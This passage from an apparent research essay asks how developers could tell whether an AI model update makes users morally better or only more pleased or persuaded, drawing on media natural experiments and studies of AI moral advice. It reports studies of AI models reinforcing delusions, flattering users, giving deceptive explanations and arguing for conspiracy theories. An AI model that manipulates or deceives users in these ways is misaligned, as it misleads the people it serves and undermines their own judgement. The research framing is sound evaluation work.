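The result also depends on the criterion. Jensen and Oster counted the situations in which a woman considered beating acceptable. Iversen and Palmer-Jones find no effect if progress means that she rejects it in every situation. They also find none among women with no schooling, who were 54% of the women in the panel. Because the data come from only 21 villages, they warn that even the significant results may be false positives. The finding on autonomy held up on its original measure, so the study still gives some evidence that television can shift what women say about their place in the family within months. Its evidence that television made violence less acceptable is much weaker.

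### Soap operas and family size in Brazil

Researchers who studied Brazil had far more places to compare and an outcome that is hard to fake. Between 1970 and 1991, the share of Brazilian households with a television rose from 8% to 81%, while the fertility rate fell from 5.8 children per woman to 2.9. The network Rede Globo broadcast very popular soap operas in which families were small. Across 115 of them, 72% of the main female characters aged 50 or under had no children and another 21% had one.

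Many other things changed in those decades, so La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2008), in *Soap Operas and Fertility*, made use of Globo's signal reaching different parts of the country in different years. They compared 3,475 areas and analysed individual women's births from 1980 to 1991. Where the signal was available, a woman's chance of giving birth in a given year was 0.6 percentage points lower, or about 6% of the average, which is close to the difference associated with two more years of education. The reduction was 8% for women aged 25–34 and 11% for those aged 35–44, with no detectable effect among younger women, which suggests that women stopped having children sooner rather than starting later.

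Over 30 years of a woman's life, 0.6 points a year adds up to roughly 0.2 fewer children. That is a real effect on behaviour, but a small part of the fall of nearly three children.

The evidence for parallel trends is better here than in India. La Ferrara and colleagues followed births from ten years before the signal's arrival to ten years after, and found no decline until it arrived. Neither the signal's future arrival nor its presence in neighbouring areas predicted current births. Governments also gave broadcasting licences to political allies, which makes it less likely that Globo expanded first into places where families were already shrinking.

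They also tried to separate the effect of the soap operas from that of television in general. Parents in areas with the signal were more likely to name children after characters in that year's soap operas, and the effect on births was stronger for women close in age to the heroines. A rival network, SBT, showed imported programmes that Brazilians did not generally see as realistic portrayals of their society, and its arrival had no significant effect on births. The comparison with SBT is the most relevant to a value change, because a developer's users already have an assistant and the update only changes what it encourages.

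The study shows that the way of life a medium portrays can change what people do, but not that smaller families are morally better.

### Facebook's spread across American colleges

Facebook started at Harvard in February 2004, then reached other American colleges one after another (Medical Xpress, 2022) before opening to the general public in September 2006. In *Social Media and Mental Health*, Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) used these arrival dates and student surveys to compare changes in mental health at colleges that had just got Facebook with changes at others. Mental health got worse after Facebook arrived, and more students said that poor mental health had harmed their academic work. Braghieri and colleagues say this was probably because Facebook led students to compare themselves unfavourably with others.

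The Times of Israel's *Facebook directly linked to decline in mental health, new study says* gives the increases as 7% for depression and 20% for anxiety. These figures are relative, so if 10% of students had been depressed (an invented rate), a 7% increase would bring that to 10.7%. The article attributes the increases to students who had an account, but the study measured what happened when Facebook arrived at a college. The distinction matters for moral influence because a comparison of colleges includes students who never joined but whose friends did, so it captures some of the spillover that a trial of individual users would miss.

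This may be one reason the result looks more serious than those of later experiments, in which people who left Facebook for a few weeks while their friends stayed felt slightly better. The periods and the product also differ, so the two kinds of study don't contradict each other.

The colleges that got Facebook first included Harvard, Columbia, Stanford and Yale. Their students differ from other students in many ways, but this biases the comparison only if their mental health was also following a different trend. The study relies on students' own reports, so it can't fully rule out that Facebook made them more willing to describe themselves as anxious.

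### When everyone gets the release at once

AI developers sometimes release features in one country before another. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) compared countries where a petition site had added an AI writing tool with countries where it hadn't. The tool changed the wording of petitions but not their outcomes. To avoid the bias that staggered releases can introduce, the study used a method by Callaway and Sant'Anna that estimates a separate effect for each group of countries at each point in time.

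More often, a new model reaches almost everyone within days. Researchers can then compare activities it should affect a lot with activities it should affect less. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) did this with monthly posts in Reddit communities. Some communities mainly answer factual questions, which ChatGPT can do directly, while others offer support from people who have been through the same thing. The study measured how each kind changed after ChatGPT's launch relative to control communities, and found that the factual ones did not lose posts.

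For the quarrel update, researchers could compare family quarrels with disputes over parking fines, if the new version handles those just as the old one did. But if users who learn to consider their sister's side also start to consider the traffic warden's, both kinds of dispute would improve, and subtracting the change in parking disputes would remove part of the update's effect.

### Looking for a bend in the trend

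Without a comparison group, researchers can still test whether a trend changed on the day a new version was released. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* using WildChat, a dataset from a website that gave people access to OpenAI's models. It contains 837,989 conversations with 167,062 users over about a year.

They worry that AI learns popular beliefs from people and repeats them back, making people's ideas more alike, and they also model this process mathematically. They used language models to extract more than five million concepts from the conversations, and focused on the 2.5% most closely related to morality, politics or religion. Then they sorted all the concepts into a tree in which broad clusters contain narrower ones.

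To measure diversity, they took pairs of concepts from users' messages and found the smallest cluster that contained both. If that cluster is usually large, people are talking about unrelated things. A score of 1 means that the concepts have nothing in common, and 0 means that they are identical. In a tree of 10,000 concepts, if the smallest shared cluster always held 100, the score would be:

(log 10,000 − log 100) ÷ log 10,000 = 0.5

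Qiu and colleagues used a regression kink design to test whether new versions mattered. It fits one curve to the data before the switch to a new version and another to the data after it, and tests whether the slope changes at the switch. Suppose, with invented numbers, that diversity falls by 0.001 a week before the switch and by 0.003 a week afterwards. Diversity doesn't jump on the day of the switch, but after 20 weeks it is 0.04 lower than it would have been on the old trend. The reasoning is that other influences, such as a gradual change in who visits the site, usually move smoothly and so wouldn't change the slope on that particular date.

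The data covered three switches, one to a new version of GPT-4 and two to new versions of GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend showed a statistically significant downward bend at all three. Qiu and colleagues also tried five other ways of measuring diversity or selecting the messages. The evidence stayed strong for the GPT-4 switch and the first GPT-3.5 switch. For the second GPT-3.5 switch, only one of the five alternatives showed a significant downward bend, and one pointed upwards.

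Changes in the overall trend could come from a change in who was using the site. Qiu and colleagues therefore followed the most active 1% of users and tested whether each person's messages became less diverse after each switch, adjusting for time, language and other differences. The estimates were negative on all six measures, but only two were statistically significant. The estimate for the main measure, based on 181 people, was not significant (p = 0.07).

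Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and say they aren't certain why diversity drops at these dates. They accept that something else could have changed at the same time, which is hard to exclude with only three dates. For example, a switch near the start of the school holidays would coincide with a sudden drop in student users. GPT-4 data are also missing for four months. Over the whole year, value-laden messages became less diverse among GPT-4 users but more diverse among GPT-3.5 users, which is hard to reconcile with a general narrowing.

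Even a solid result would show a moral improvement only if combined with a moral premise. Diversity would fall if users stopped thinking for themselves, but also if fewer of them asked for help defending racial prejudice. It could even fall because many people started using the new version for one task it does well, such as writing sermons, without changing their beliefs.

### A rise that nobody could attribute

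Anthropic had far more data and still couldn't tell whether a release had caused a worrying trend. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations that could disempower users by distorting their beliefs about reality, replacing their value judgements with the AI's, or taking over decisions that ought to express their own values. If the woman who shouted at her sister asks Claude whether her sister is toxic and accepts a flat yes, she has handed over a value judgement. If she sends her sister Claude's message word for word, she may have handed over an action.

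The researchers took 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model screened out those with little relevance, such as purely technical work. A larger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe", and more than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's. It gave a "severe" rating for distorting reality to 0.076% of conversations (about one in 1,300), and severe cases of the other two kinds were rarer. Moderate and severe cases together were much more common in some areas, making up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

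These ratings measure the potential for harm, since a transcript rarely shows what a person values or does next. Signs of actual harm were rarer. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief and sometimes acted on it. In 0.018%, they had acted in a way that didn't reflect their values, for example by sending a message the AI had drafted and then regretting it. Many people who regret a message never tell the AI, so the true rates are probably higher.

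Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Users rated potentially disempowering conversations better than average. Ratings were well below average when users had already acted against their values, but above average when they had come to believe something false. People seem to mark an answer down once they regret acting on it, but stay pleased if they never discover the mistake.

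The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 in May. Sharma and colleagues give several reasons not to blame those models for the rise, despite the timing.

The rise took months, whereas a change in the model's answers should show up almost at once. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started to rate it. Conversations also shifted towards riskier subjects, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the rates rose within those subjects too.

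Better models alone can produce such a rise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that users rate 1,000 conversations a month, of which 50 are disempowering and 450 are rated to complain about plain errors. If a new model makes fewer errors and users make 300 fewer of these complaints, the disempowering share rises from 5% (50 in 1,000) to 7.1% (50 in 700), although no more people are at risk.

The slow rise doesn't rule out the new models as a cause either. If a model encourages people to rely on it, their habits may take months to change, and the measure reflects what users do as well as what Claude does. Anthropic could isolate the models' direct effect by having the old and new models answer the same stored messages. To find out whether the release had changed the users, it would also have needed a holdback group.

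### Changes without a date

All these methods depend on knowing when the model changed and for whom. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, show how badly that can go wrong. They ran 20-turn conversations in which another AI played a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. Part of their audit used OpenAI's endpoint for its GPT-5 chat model, the address through which outside software reaches the model. They compared their results from early October 2025 with mid-August results from the same endpoint on Spiral-Bench, an existing benchmark.

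In August, the model showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing delusions, as helpful behaviour, such as pushing back. In October, the ratio was roughly reversed, although the endpoint's name was the same. The comparison used only 14 scenarios, but GPT-4o's endpoint scored about the same in both months, so a difference in how the two teams ran the test is unlikely to explain the reversal. OpenAI's October 3 update for sensitive conversations may explain it.

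A study of how GPT-5 affected people that autumn would have averaged two models with nearly opposite behaviour. A silent change can also hide a real effect in a comparison of countries. Suppose the quarrel update raises repair by two points. If the developer quietly gives the late countries the same behaviour in March, both groups improve equally and the estimate is zero. If the early countries already had it for half of the "before" period, their starting figure includes one of the two points, and the estimate is one point.

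*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) put the same questions to five chatbots twice a day for 30 days. It reports that one chatbot's judgements became more cautious after a change that users could see mainly as a renamed option. It also notes that Mistral, a French AI company, began moving accounts to a new interface in phases on September 14, 2026, without stating which model runs in its "Think" mode. A phased move could be a very good natural experiment if the company published which accounts moved when and what changed.

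Until companies do that, researchers can keep their own record by sending the same messages every day. For the quarrel update, these could be a few dozen quarrels, each told from both sides. Researchers should send them through the product people use, because a model's responses there can differ from those through its endpoint. In the October audit, GPT-4o referred people to outside help 40 times as often in ChatGPT as through its endpoint.

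### Bans, outages and retirements

Some events take an assistant away from people who didn't choose to give it up. In spring 2023, Italy's data protection authority forced ChatGPT offline there for about four weeks. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared the output of programmers in Italy and other European countries. Output in Italy fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while more people began using tools to get around such blocks. These workarounds would weaken a study of quarrels during a ban, because many of the people who rely most on the assistant would soon regain access. A ban also can't show the effect of changing an assistant's values, because it removes the assistant altogether.

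Outages are harder to evade but usually last only hours. They could show whether people who can't reach the assistant after an evening quarrel will phone a friend instead, or send an angrier message, but not how a friendship changes over a year. The gap in WildChat's GPT-4 data lasted much longer, from July to November 2023. Researchers could compare people who had relied on GPT-4 there with people who had used GPT-3.5 all along, though the GPT-4 users may have gone to another site.

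Model retirements are the natural experiments most like a value change, because users lose one character and get another. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o in August 2025 and restored it within days for paying subscribers only, it created two groups with different access. Subscribers differ from other users, but comparing how each group's behaviour changed would account for that if both groups had been following the same trend. The studies of that episode described earlier analysed what people posted about losing the model, so they can't show how those people then treated others.

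Most studies of ordinary updates have the same limit. They can show a developer that users noticed something, but not what happened to the sister. For example, *The Day My Chatbot Changed* (2026) matched Google Play reviews of a chatbot to versions of its app and found that certain updates drew more negative reviews. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) tracked Reddit discussion around six model releases.

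Researchers need a survey that is already running when an AI model is unexpectedly banned or retired if they want to learn how the event affects two people's relationship. They can't go back afterward and ask the pair how they were getting on the week before. A panel of pairs recruited before they quarrel would provide that baseline for whichever event came next.

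## Telling better moral influence from more pleasing or more persuasive behaviour

Suppose that after a year-long trial of the quarrel update, users who got it apologise more often than users who kept the old version, say they understand the other side better, and are more satisfied with how their quarrels end. They may now judge quarrels better and treat people more fairly. But they may only be more pleased with the assistant, which affects their other answers. Or they may have adopted the assistant's view that people should hear the other side and apologise, but would have adopted a different view just as readily.

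Random assignment can show that an update caused a result, but not whether it did so through better moral influence, more pleasing behaviour or more persuasive behaviour. More than one of these explanations can be true, since an update may improve some users' judgement and only please others.

### Influence without a direction

A model can change people's moral judgements considerably without improving them, as Lyu and colleagues' experiment with a rule-based and an outcome-based model shows. The 124 participants judged 20 dilemmas alone, again a week later after discussing each one with their model, and alone once more two weeks after that.

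Each dilemma concerns a harmful act. In ten of them the harm leads to the better overall result, so rule-based and outcome-based morality disagree about it. In the other ten it doesn't, so both reject it. Psychologists usually turn the answers into two scores:

outcome score = share of acts rejected when both moralities reject them − share rejected when they disagree

rule score = share rejected when they disagree ÷ (1 − outcome score)

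Someone who rejects nine of the ten acts that both moralities condemn and five of the other ten has an outcome score of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 and a rule score of 0.5 ÷ 0.6 = 0.83. The scores are separate, so a person can score high on both.

Each model raised the score for the view it argued for and left the other score roughly unchanged. The groups initially differed by 0.90 standard deviations on the rule score and 0.98 on the outcome score. Two weeks later, those differences had shrunk to 0.53 and 0.73. The models shifted people's judgements in different directions by similar amounts, so the size of the effect doesn't show which group's judgement improved.

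The two-week figures are rough because the sample was so small, with 95% confidence intervals from about 0.2 to 0.9 for rules and from 0.4 to 1.1 for outcomes. The experiment had no group without AI, so it can't show how much people's answers would have changed just from thinking about the same dilemmas again. Lyu and colleagues added such a group in a second experiment with 274 people. Compared with people who judged alone, those who talked to the rule-based model scored 0.77 standard deviations higher on rules, and those who talked to the outcome-based model scored 0.67 higher on outcomes.

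*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports that a chatbot led the same people to judge some wrongs more leniently and others more severely. At the University of Hong Kong, 53 people rated eight minor wrongs, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After each rating, they talked to a chatbot for five minutes. In four conversations, the chatbot argued for leniency if the person had rated the wrong above 5 and for severity if they had rated it below 5. In the other four, it chatted about neutral topics, such as whether the person preferred cats or dogs.

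Among the 26 people who gave both kinds of rating, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 when the chatbot argued for severity and fell from 7.5 to 7.1 when it argued for leniency. Two weeks later the averages were 4.7 and 7.0. Participants did not rate the persuasive chatbot as significantly more likeable or more convincing than the neutral one, which suggests that a model can influence people without pleasing them more. But a sample of 53 can't rule out a difference in liking of almost half a standard deviation.

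The design is also vulnerable to regression to the mean. Someone who gives a wrong an 8 on a day when they feel severe will probably rate it lower next time, whatever happens in between. Because the starting rating decided which way the chatbot argued, this drift and the persuasion always moved ratings in the same direction. Teng and colleagues checked for drift by examining high and low first ratings separately in the neutral condition. Neither changed significantly within the session, so drift doesn't explain the immediate effect. Over the next two weeks, however, the high ratings fell significantly. Some of what looks like lasting persuasion is therefore probably drift, and the paper's finding that the effect grew over time is doubtful. The neutral conversations also never mentioned the wrong, so people might have moderated some ratings after discussing it for five minutes with a chatbot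 that wasn't trying to persuade them.

*Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) reports that 6,896 people in 12 countries trusted AI advisers less than human ones but still tended to shift their moral judgements towards the AI's advice. Asking users how much they trust an assistant is therefore a poor way to measure its influence on them.

### What each explanation predicts

To separate the explanations, researchers need tests on which they predict different results. The table gives five for the quarrel update.

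| Test | People judge or act better | People are merely more pleased | People have merely adopted the model's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the other person reports | Fairer treatment, mainly where the user was at fault | No gain, or a loss | More apologies, whoever was at fault |
| New quarrels, without the assistant | Better answers, even where its usual advice is wrong | No change | Its usual advice, even where that is wrong |
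| Badly argued advice | Users reject it more often | Users accept it if it flatters them | Users accept it if it fits the view they adopted |
| Choice by people who know both versions | They choose the new one and still do later | They choose whichever is pleasanter | They choose whichever they used last |
| A version with opposite values | It does worse by other people | It scores as well if it is as pleasant | It scores as well on its own terms |

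The first row needs care, because a persuaded user can also please her sister. Suppose that outside readers, who see both accounts of each quarrel, decide whether the user was at fault. All the figures here are invented:

| | Apologised when at fault | Apologised when not at fault | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 40% | 20% | 20 points |
| New version, if users judge better | 55% | 10% | 45 points |
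| New version, if users have adopted its view | 55% | 35% | 20 points |

If users have adopted the model's view, they apologise most often overall, and the people they quarrel with may be happiest. However, these users are no better than before at telling when they owe an apology. This is evident from the gap between the first two columns, but not from the total number of apologies.

### New quarrels without the assistant

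If people give good answers about new quarrels without the assistant, that is fairly good evidence that the change did more than make the assistant pleasing, because liking a product doesn't help anyone see a stranger's point of view. It is weaker evidence against persuasion, since people can also keep a new opinion when the assistant is absent.

Lyu and colleagues saw something like this in their second experiment. After the dilemmas, participants imagined that their local government was considering 11 new policies, none of which the models had mentioned. Lyu and colleagues estimate that the rule-based model, by strengthening people's attachment to rules, made them less willing to vote for any of the 11. On a 7-point scale of agreement, the estimated effect was −0.52 for free choice on abortion, −0.44 for mandatory vaccination and −0.31 for allowing torture in the interrogation of terrorists.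 The outcome-based model had no significant effect of this kind.

These estimates assume that the opposition was caused by a stronger attachment to rules, which the researchers measured but did not assign separately. If the estimates are right, the model's influence spread to questions it had never raised, but few people would call all of those shifts improvements. Most people who welcome less support for torture would not also welcome less support for vaccination, or the reverse. Participants seem to have become generally reluctant to endorse new measures, whether good or bad.

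The new cases should therefore include some where the assistant's usual advice is wrong. The quarrel update encourages people to consider the other side and to admit fault. One case could involve a woman whose partner has taken her bank card and calls her selfish for objecting. Someone who has merely absorbed the update's habit will suggest that she think about his stress at work and apologise for raising her voice, while someone with better judgement will see that this advice is wrong here. Researchers should have outside readers, including people who have been in such situations, agree on the answers before the trial.

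### Badly argued advice

If users have learned to judge reasons, they should follow good advice more readily than bad. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) tested how people respond to both, using everyday dilemmas between selfishness and generosity. In one, someone has promised to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200, then finds it would sell for $300 online.

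In the third experiment, 663 people in the UK answered a dilemma, asked an AI about other problems, and then saw its advice on the original dilemma, which was always to choose the selfish option. One group got sensible reasons for the advice. A second got no reasons, only the recommendation padded with a restatement of the facts. A third got absurd reasons, such as that laptops can become sentient and might feel underappreciated at $200.

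The recommendation without reasons moved people 6.9 points towards the selfish option on a 100-point scale. Sensible reasons moved them no further, as far as the experiment could detect, and absurd reasons moved them 6.9 points the other way. Landes and colleagues conclude that people check only whether advice seems good enough, and follow the recommendation itself unless something looks badly wrong. They had not predicted the effect of absurd reasons in their registration, so that result needs repeating.

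The AI's track record also made no detectable difference to its influence. In the second experiment, 490 people first got either useful answers from the AI or nonsense, such as being told that the office needed three varieties of potted plant when they asked about lazy teammates. Those who got nonsense rated the AI as far less trustworthy, but its later advice on the dilemma influenced them about as much as it influenced the others.

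Researchers disagree about whether people follow moral advice more readily when it comes with reasons. In *Justification optional*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2026) ran an experiment with 1,269 people, who accepted advice with reasons no more readily than advice without, whether it seemed to come from ChatGPT or from a human adviser. An earlier paper, *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), suggests that dilemmas are so ambiguous that people may follow the advice and ignore the arguments. But *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) reports that recommendations with reasoning influenced people about as much as human social pressure did, while recommendations without an explanation had less influence. The effect of reasons may depend on the task, so a developer should test it on its own users.

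Absurd advice would be too easy a test for the quarrel update. Most people already reject talk of sentient laptops, so users of both versions would pass a trial that used such reasons. Plausible bad arguments are more dangerous. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) reports that when an AI deliberately misjudged news headlines and explained its verdict, the explanations changed people's beliefs more than honest explanations did.

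A harder test would have the assistant tell the woman that her sister has cancelled once before, so her sister has never really cared about their mother. The conclusion doesn't follow, but an angry person might accept it. Researchers could adapt a task from Akbulut and colleagues, in which an AI suggested impossible uses for a household item. Participants decided which suggestions to accept, believing that their bonus partly depended on giving plausible uses. A moral version should present sound and faulty arguments in random order, some for apologising and some against. Someone who rejects everything would catch all the faulty arguments, so the score should again be a gap, the share of sound arguments accepted minus the share of faulty arguments accepted.

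Researchers also have to observe what people accept, because people describe their own reasoning badly. In the third experiment by Landes and colleagues, people who got sensible reasons were more likely to say the reasons had made them rethink their answer, though their answers had shifted no further than those of people who got none.

### People who know both versions

People who have used both versions will prefer the new one if it is merely more pleasing, so a single vote among them, as in Mill's test, won't show whether it is morally better.

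It can help to ask users for their verdict after they have seen how the advice turned out, rather than right after they get it. Sharma and colleagues found that users favourably rated conversations that risked replacing their value judgement with Claude's, but not those where this had clearly happened. This suggests that users may change their minds later, but doesn't prove it, because the two sets of conversations came from different people.

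Researchers should also vary the order, with half of the users starting on the old version and half on the new, then switching. If the new version is better, both halves should tend to prefer it. If each version only persuades users to share its outlook, they will tend to prefer whichever they used last. Users should vote again after a month without either version, to allow time for the last one's influence to fade.

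It also helps to tell users what the developer was trying to do. The participants in Hong Kong did not know that the chatbot was meant to influence them. A user who learns that the new version was meant to make her more willing to admit fault may still be glad of it, or she may feel manipulated and withdraw her approval. Persuasion that works only while people are unaware of it is hard to defend as an improvement, even if they were content at the time.

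### A version with the opposite values

Researchers can also build a model that influences users in the opposite direction and see whether it does as well on the developer's measures. For the quarrel update, that model should urge users to trust their anger and hold their ground, with the same skill and warmth as the updated model. The old flattering version isn't a suitable comparison because it argues poorly.

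Comparing the two opposite versions mainly tests the measures. Users of both versions would probably say that they handle quarrels better than they used to. A question that gets the same answer from both groups detects influence but not improvement, so the developer should not count it as evidence. A measure passes the test if, for example, the people on the other side of the quarrels report fairer treatment under one version but not under its opposite.

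Conspiracy theories are a good first test of the method because most of them are false, whereas people rarely agree on the right answer to a moral question. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked nearly 4,000 Americans to name a theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned each person to an AI that argued for or against it. OpenAI's ordinary GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points out of 100 when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.9 when it argued against. People rated the arguments for the theory as stronger and more informative than the arguments against it. A researcher could not have told which version was truthful from the amount of influence or from users' opinion of the AI.

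Checking for transfer to other beliefs would not have revealed it either. In another of the experiments, which used GPT-4o without its safeguards, people's belief in theories they had not discussed also rose or fell depending on which side the AI took.

The effects of the two versions diverged in one experiment when both were told to use only accurate claims. The version arguing for the theory then raised belief by only 4.6 points, while the version arguing against it still lowered belief by 11.0. Part of this difference arose because the first version sometimes ended up arguing against the theory. After a second conversation that corrected the AI's false claims, people who had heard the case for a theory believed it less than they had at the start, whereas corrections did not undo the effect of the case against it.

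A developer could set similar conditions for the quarrel update and its opposite. Both versions would have to report accurately what the user had said and describe the other person's position fairly, and each user would then hear the best reply to the advice she got. If only one version still influenced users after that, that would be some reason to think it had the better case. This test won't settle every dispute, however. The rule-based and outcome-based models of Lyu and colleagues could probably both keep their influence under it, since philosophers have argued over those two positions for centuries without either side relying on false facts.

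The opposite version could also damage real relationships, so researchers should test it briefly, on invented quarrels, and explain its purpose to participants afterwards.

### Putting the results together

No single test separates all three explanations, but researchers can combine several tests using Bayes' rule. They multiply each explanation's probability before the trial by the chance of seeing the result if that explanation were true. They then divide each product by the sum of all three products, so that the probabilities add up to 100%.

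Here is an invented example. Before the trial, the researchers give each explanation the same probability, one in three. They then learn that users' satisfaction has risen, which they consider 50% likely if the update made people better, 90% likely if it is merely more pleasing and 60% likely if it is merely more persuasive. The probability of "better" becomes:

(⅓ × 0.5) ÷ (⅓ × 0.5 + ⅓ × 0.9 + ⅓ × 0.6) = 25%

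Next, people on the other side of the quarrels report gains. Finally, users judge new cases well without the assistant and reject bad arguments. The example counts these two findings as one result. Each table cell gives the likelihood of the new result if the explanation is true, followed by the probability of the explanation once the researchers know the result.

| Result | Better | More pleasing | More persuasive |
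|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction rises | 0.5 → 25% | 0.9 → 45% | 0.6 → 30% |
| Other people report gains | 0.7 → 47% | 0.2 → 24% | 0.35 → 28% |
| Users judge new cases well and reject bad arguments | 0.6 → 84% | 0.1 → 7% | 0.1 → 8% |

The rise in satisfaction lowers the probability that the update made people better, from 33% to 25%, because a merely pleasing update would produce it more reliably. The other two results raise that probability because they would be fairly surprising if the update were only pleasing or persuasive. If the other people had reported no gains, it would have dropped to 12% at that point.

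Multiplying likelihoods like this assumes that the results are independent under each explanation. For example, it assumes that if the update is merely pleasing, learning that other people reported gains doesn't raise the probability that users will pass the last test. This assumption is doubtful when the same users produced both results, because volunteers who guess what the researchers hope to find may treat their sisters with special care during the trial and also write carefully balanced answers.

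Suppose the last test succeeds under "more pleasing" and "more persuasive" only in trials where other people also report gains. The chance of getting both results is then 0.1 under each explanation, instead of the 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 and 0.35 × 0.1 = 0.035 obtained by multiplying the table's figures. If the results are still independent under "better", the probability of "better" falls from 84% to 58%. If the results overlap completely under all three explanations, the gains for other people add no evidence beyond the last test, and the probability of "better" is 67%.

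Researchers can reduce the overlap by collecting the results from separate groups. One random group of pairs could supply the other people's reports while another takes the tests on new cases.

The conclusion also depends on the starting probabilities. A critic who thinks that most updates merely please or persuade might give "better" only 10% and split the rest equally. If the same three results are independent, they would raise the critic's 10% to 54%, which is a large change but not enough to bring agreement.

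The likelihoods are partly guesswork, but researchers could improve them by building one version that only flatters and another that only argues well for an arbitrary view, then measuring how often each passes the tests. If the flattering version produced gains for other people in half of its trials, the table's figure of 0.2 would be too low. Researchers should also publish their likelihoods before the trial, because it is easy to remember a result afterwards as more surprising than it was.

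### Adopting a correct view on trust

A critic may object that the persuasive explanation doesn't describe a failure. Hardly anyone has checked that there are more than four phases of matter, and people who believe it because a physicist said so are right to. Similarly, if people ought to hear the other side of a quarrel, a user who listens to her sister's side because the assistant told her to has improved, and her sister gets the same fair hearing whatever the user's reason.

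The critic is right about the sister. An update that leads people to treat one another more fairly has done some good even if they can't explain why they changed. But the objection assumes that the view is correct. Users' adopting it doesn't show that, because participants in Lyu and colleagues' study adopted whichever view they heard. Researchers need other evidence that the advice was good, such as what happened to the people on the other side.

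Trust in a physicist is also reasonable because people would stop believing one who kept talking nonsense. In Landes and colleagues' second experiment, an AI's record of nonsense didn't make people noticeably more cautious about its next piece of advice. Trust that doesn't respond to the AI's record doesn't protect people if a later version gets worse.

In a made-up example, each quarrel has one right response and one wrong one. One user always follows the assistant's advice. Another thinks it over, and so follows good advice 90% of the time and rejects bad advice 50% of the time.

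| Share of the assistant's advice that is right | Right responses, user who always follows it | Right responses, user who thinks it over |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 86% |
| 60% | 60% | 74% |

A user who follows the assistant does better than one who thinks it over only when the assistant is right more than about 83% of the time. Developers change their models often, sometimes without announcing it, so a user can't be sure which row applies to her.

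Many philosophers object to moral deference even when the adviser is right. Landes and colleagues give the example of someone who believes that eating meat is wrong only because a friend, a priest or an ethics professor says so. Philosophers have argued that such a person doesn't grow morally and isn't being true to themselves. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) adds that people who leave moral decisions to AI risk losing the ability to make them, and argues that an AI can bring about genuine moral enhancement only by showing users correct and convincing reasoning. Defenders of AI advisers put more weight on results. Someone who regularly misjudges family quarrels may do less harm by trusting good advice than by practising her own judgement.

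*Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025), which is about expert knowledge in general, takes a position between these two. It treats an AI's answer as one part of a person's total evidence and warns against deferring blindly. A user who followed this advice would take seriously the assistant's suggestion that she may have been unfair, but would also consider what she knows about her sister that the assistant doesn't. Few people seem to do this when they ask for a verdict. In the conversations where Sharma and colleagues saw a moderate or severe risk that Claude would replace a user's value judgement, nearly all users were asking for its moral opinion, and they rarely pushed back.

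A developer that claims only a moral improvement needs evidence that the people users quarrel with benefited. To claim moral progress in Buchanan and Powell's robust sense, it also needs good results on tests with new cases and bad arguments. Without those results, the benefit may depend on the assistant continuing to give good advice, so the developer has to check for it again with every new version.

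## Whether the evidence can be gathered once a system is used worldwide

To check each new version, a developer needs people whom that version hasn't influenced. They are easy to find while only a few thousand users are trying it. A sceptic can object that once a billion people use an assistant, nobody is left to compare them with, and that the standards people judge it by come partly from the assistant itself. These objections are separate and differ greatly in strength.

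### Finding people without the assistant

*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) puts the number of people in the EU who use ChatGPT's search function at 159.1 million, about a third of the population. Other people there use ChatGPT only to chat. Worldwide, its 1.2 billion weekly users are only about 15% of humanity, but many of the rest are small children or have no reliable internet connection, so researchers can learn little from them about what the woman who shouted at her sister would have done without an assistant.

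A developer can test a value change without people who have never used AI, because at any release it can keep a holdback group of users on the old version for comparison.

Researchers can temporarily create a group without AI. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to stay off AI assistants for either fourteen days or one. The fourteen-day group became slightly less lonely than the one-day group (β = −0.10, p = 0.03), met more people in person and spent more time socialising. The difference in loneliness was still there two weeks after they had gone back to AI (β = −0.16, p = 0.02). These differences appeared even though 84.4% of participants used AI mostly for productivity. Some said they had asked other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to AI.

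As more people use AI, a group that gives it up will represent something different. The people who gave up AI in this trial could turn to others for help. Tappin points out that the friend someone would have called may be busy with a chatbot. In ten years, a colleague asked for help might just pass the question to an assistant. The trial would then measure what it is like to be the only person without AI, not what life is like in a world without it.

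### Non-users, rivals and effects of scale

Assigning whole towns to receive an update or not limits interference between users and non-users, but norms also spread through films, workplaces and relatives abroad. Suppose, with invented numbers, that giving everyone the quarrel update raises the share of quarrels with a fair hearing by ten percentage points, and that the share in a town without the update rises by four points through its neighbours' influence. Comparing the towns would then show an effect of six points. That estimate is too low but still useful, and it would be closer to ten in the early months, before the norm had spread.

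The developer could also withhold the behaviour in some languages, since a norm probably spreads more slowly from Hungarian to Finnish speakers than from one town to the next. But there are few widely spoken languages, so this design would detect only large effects.

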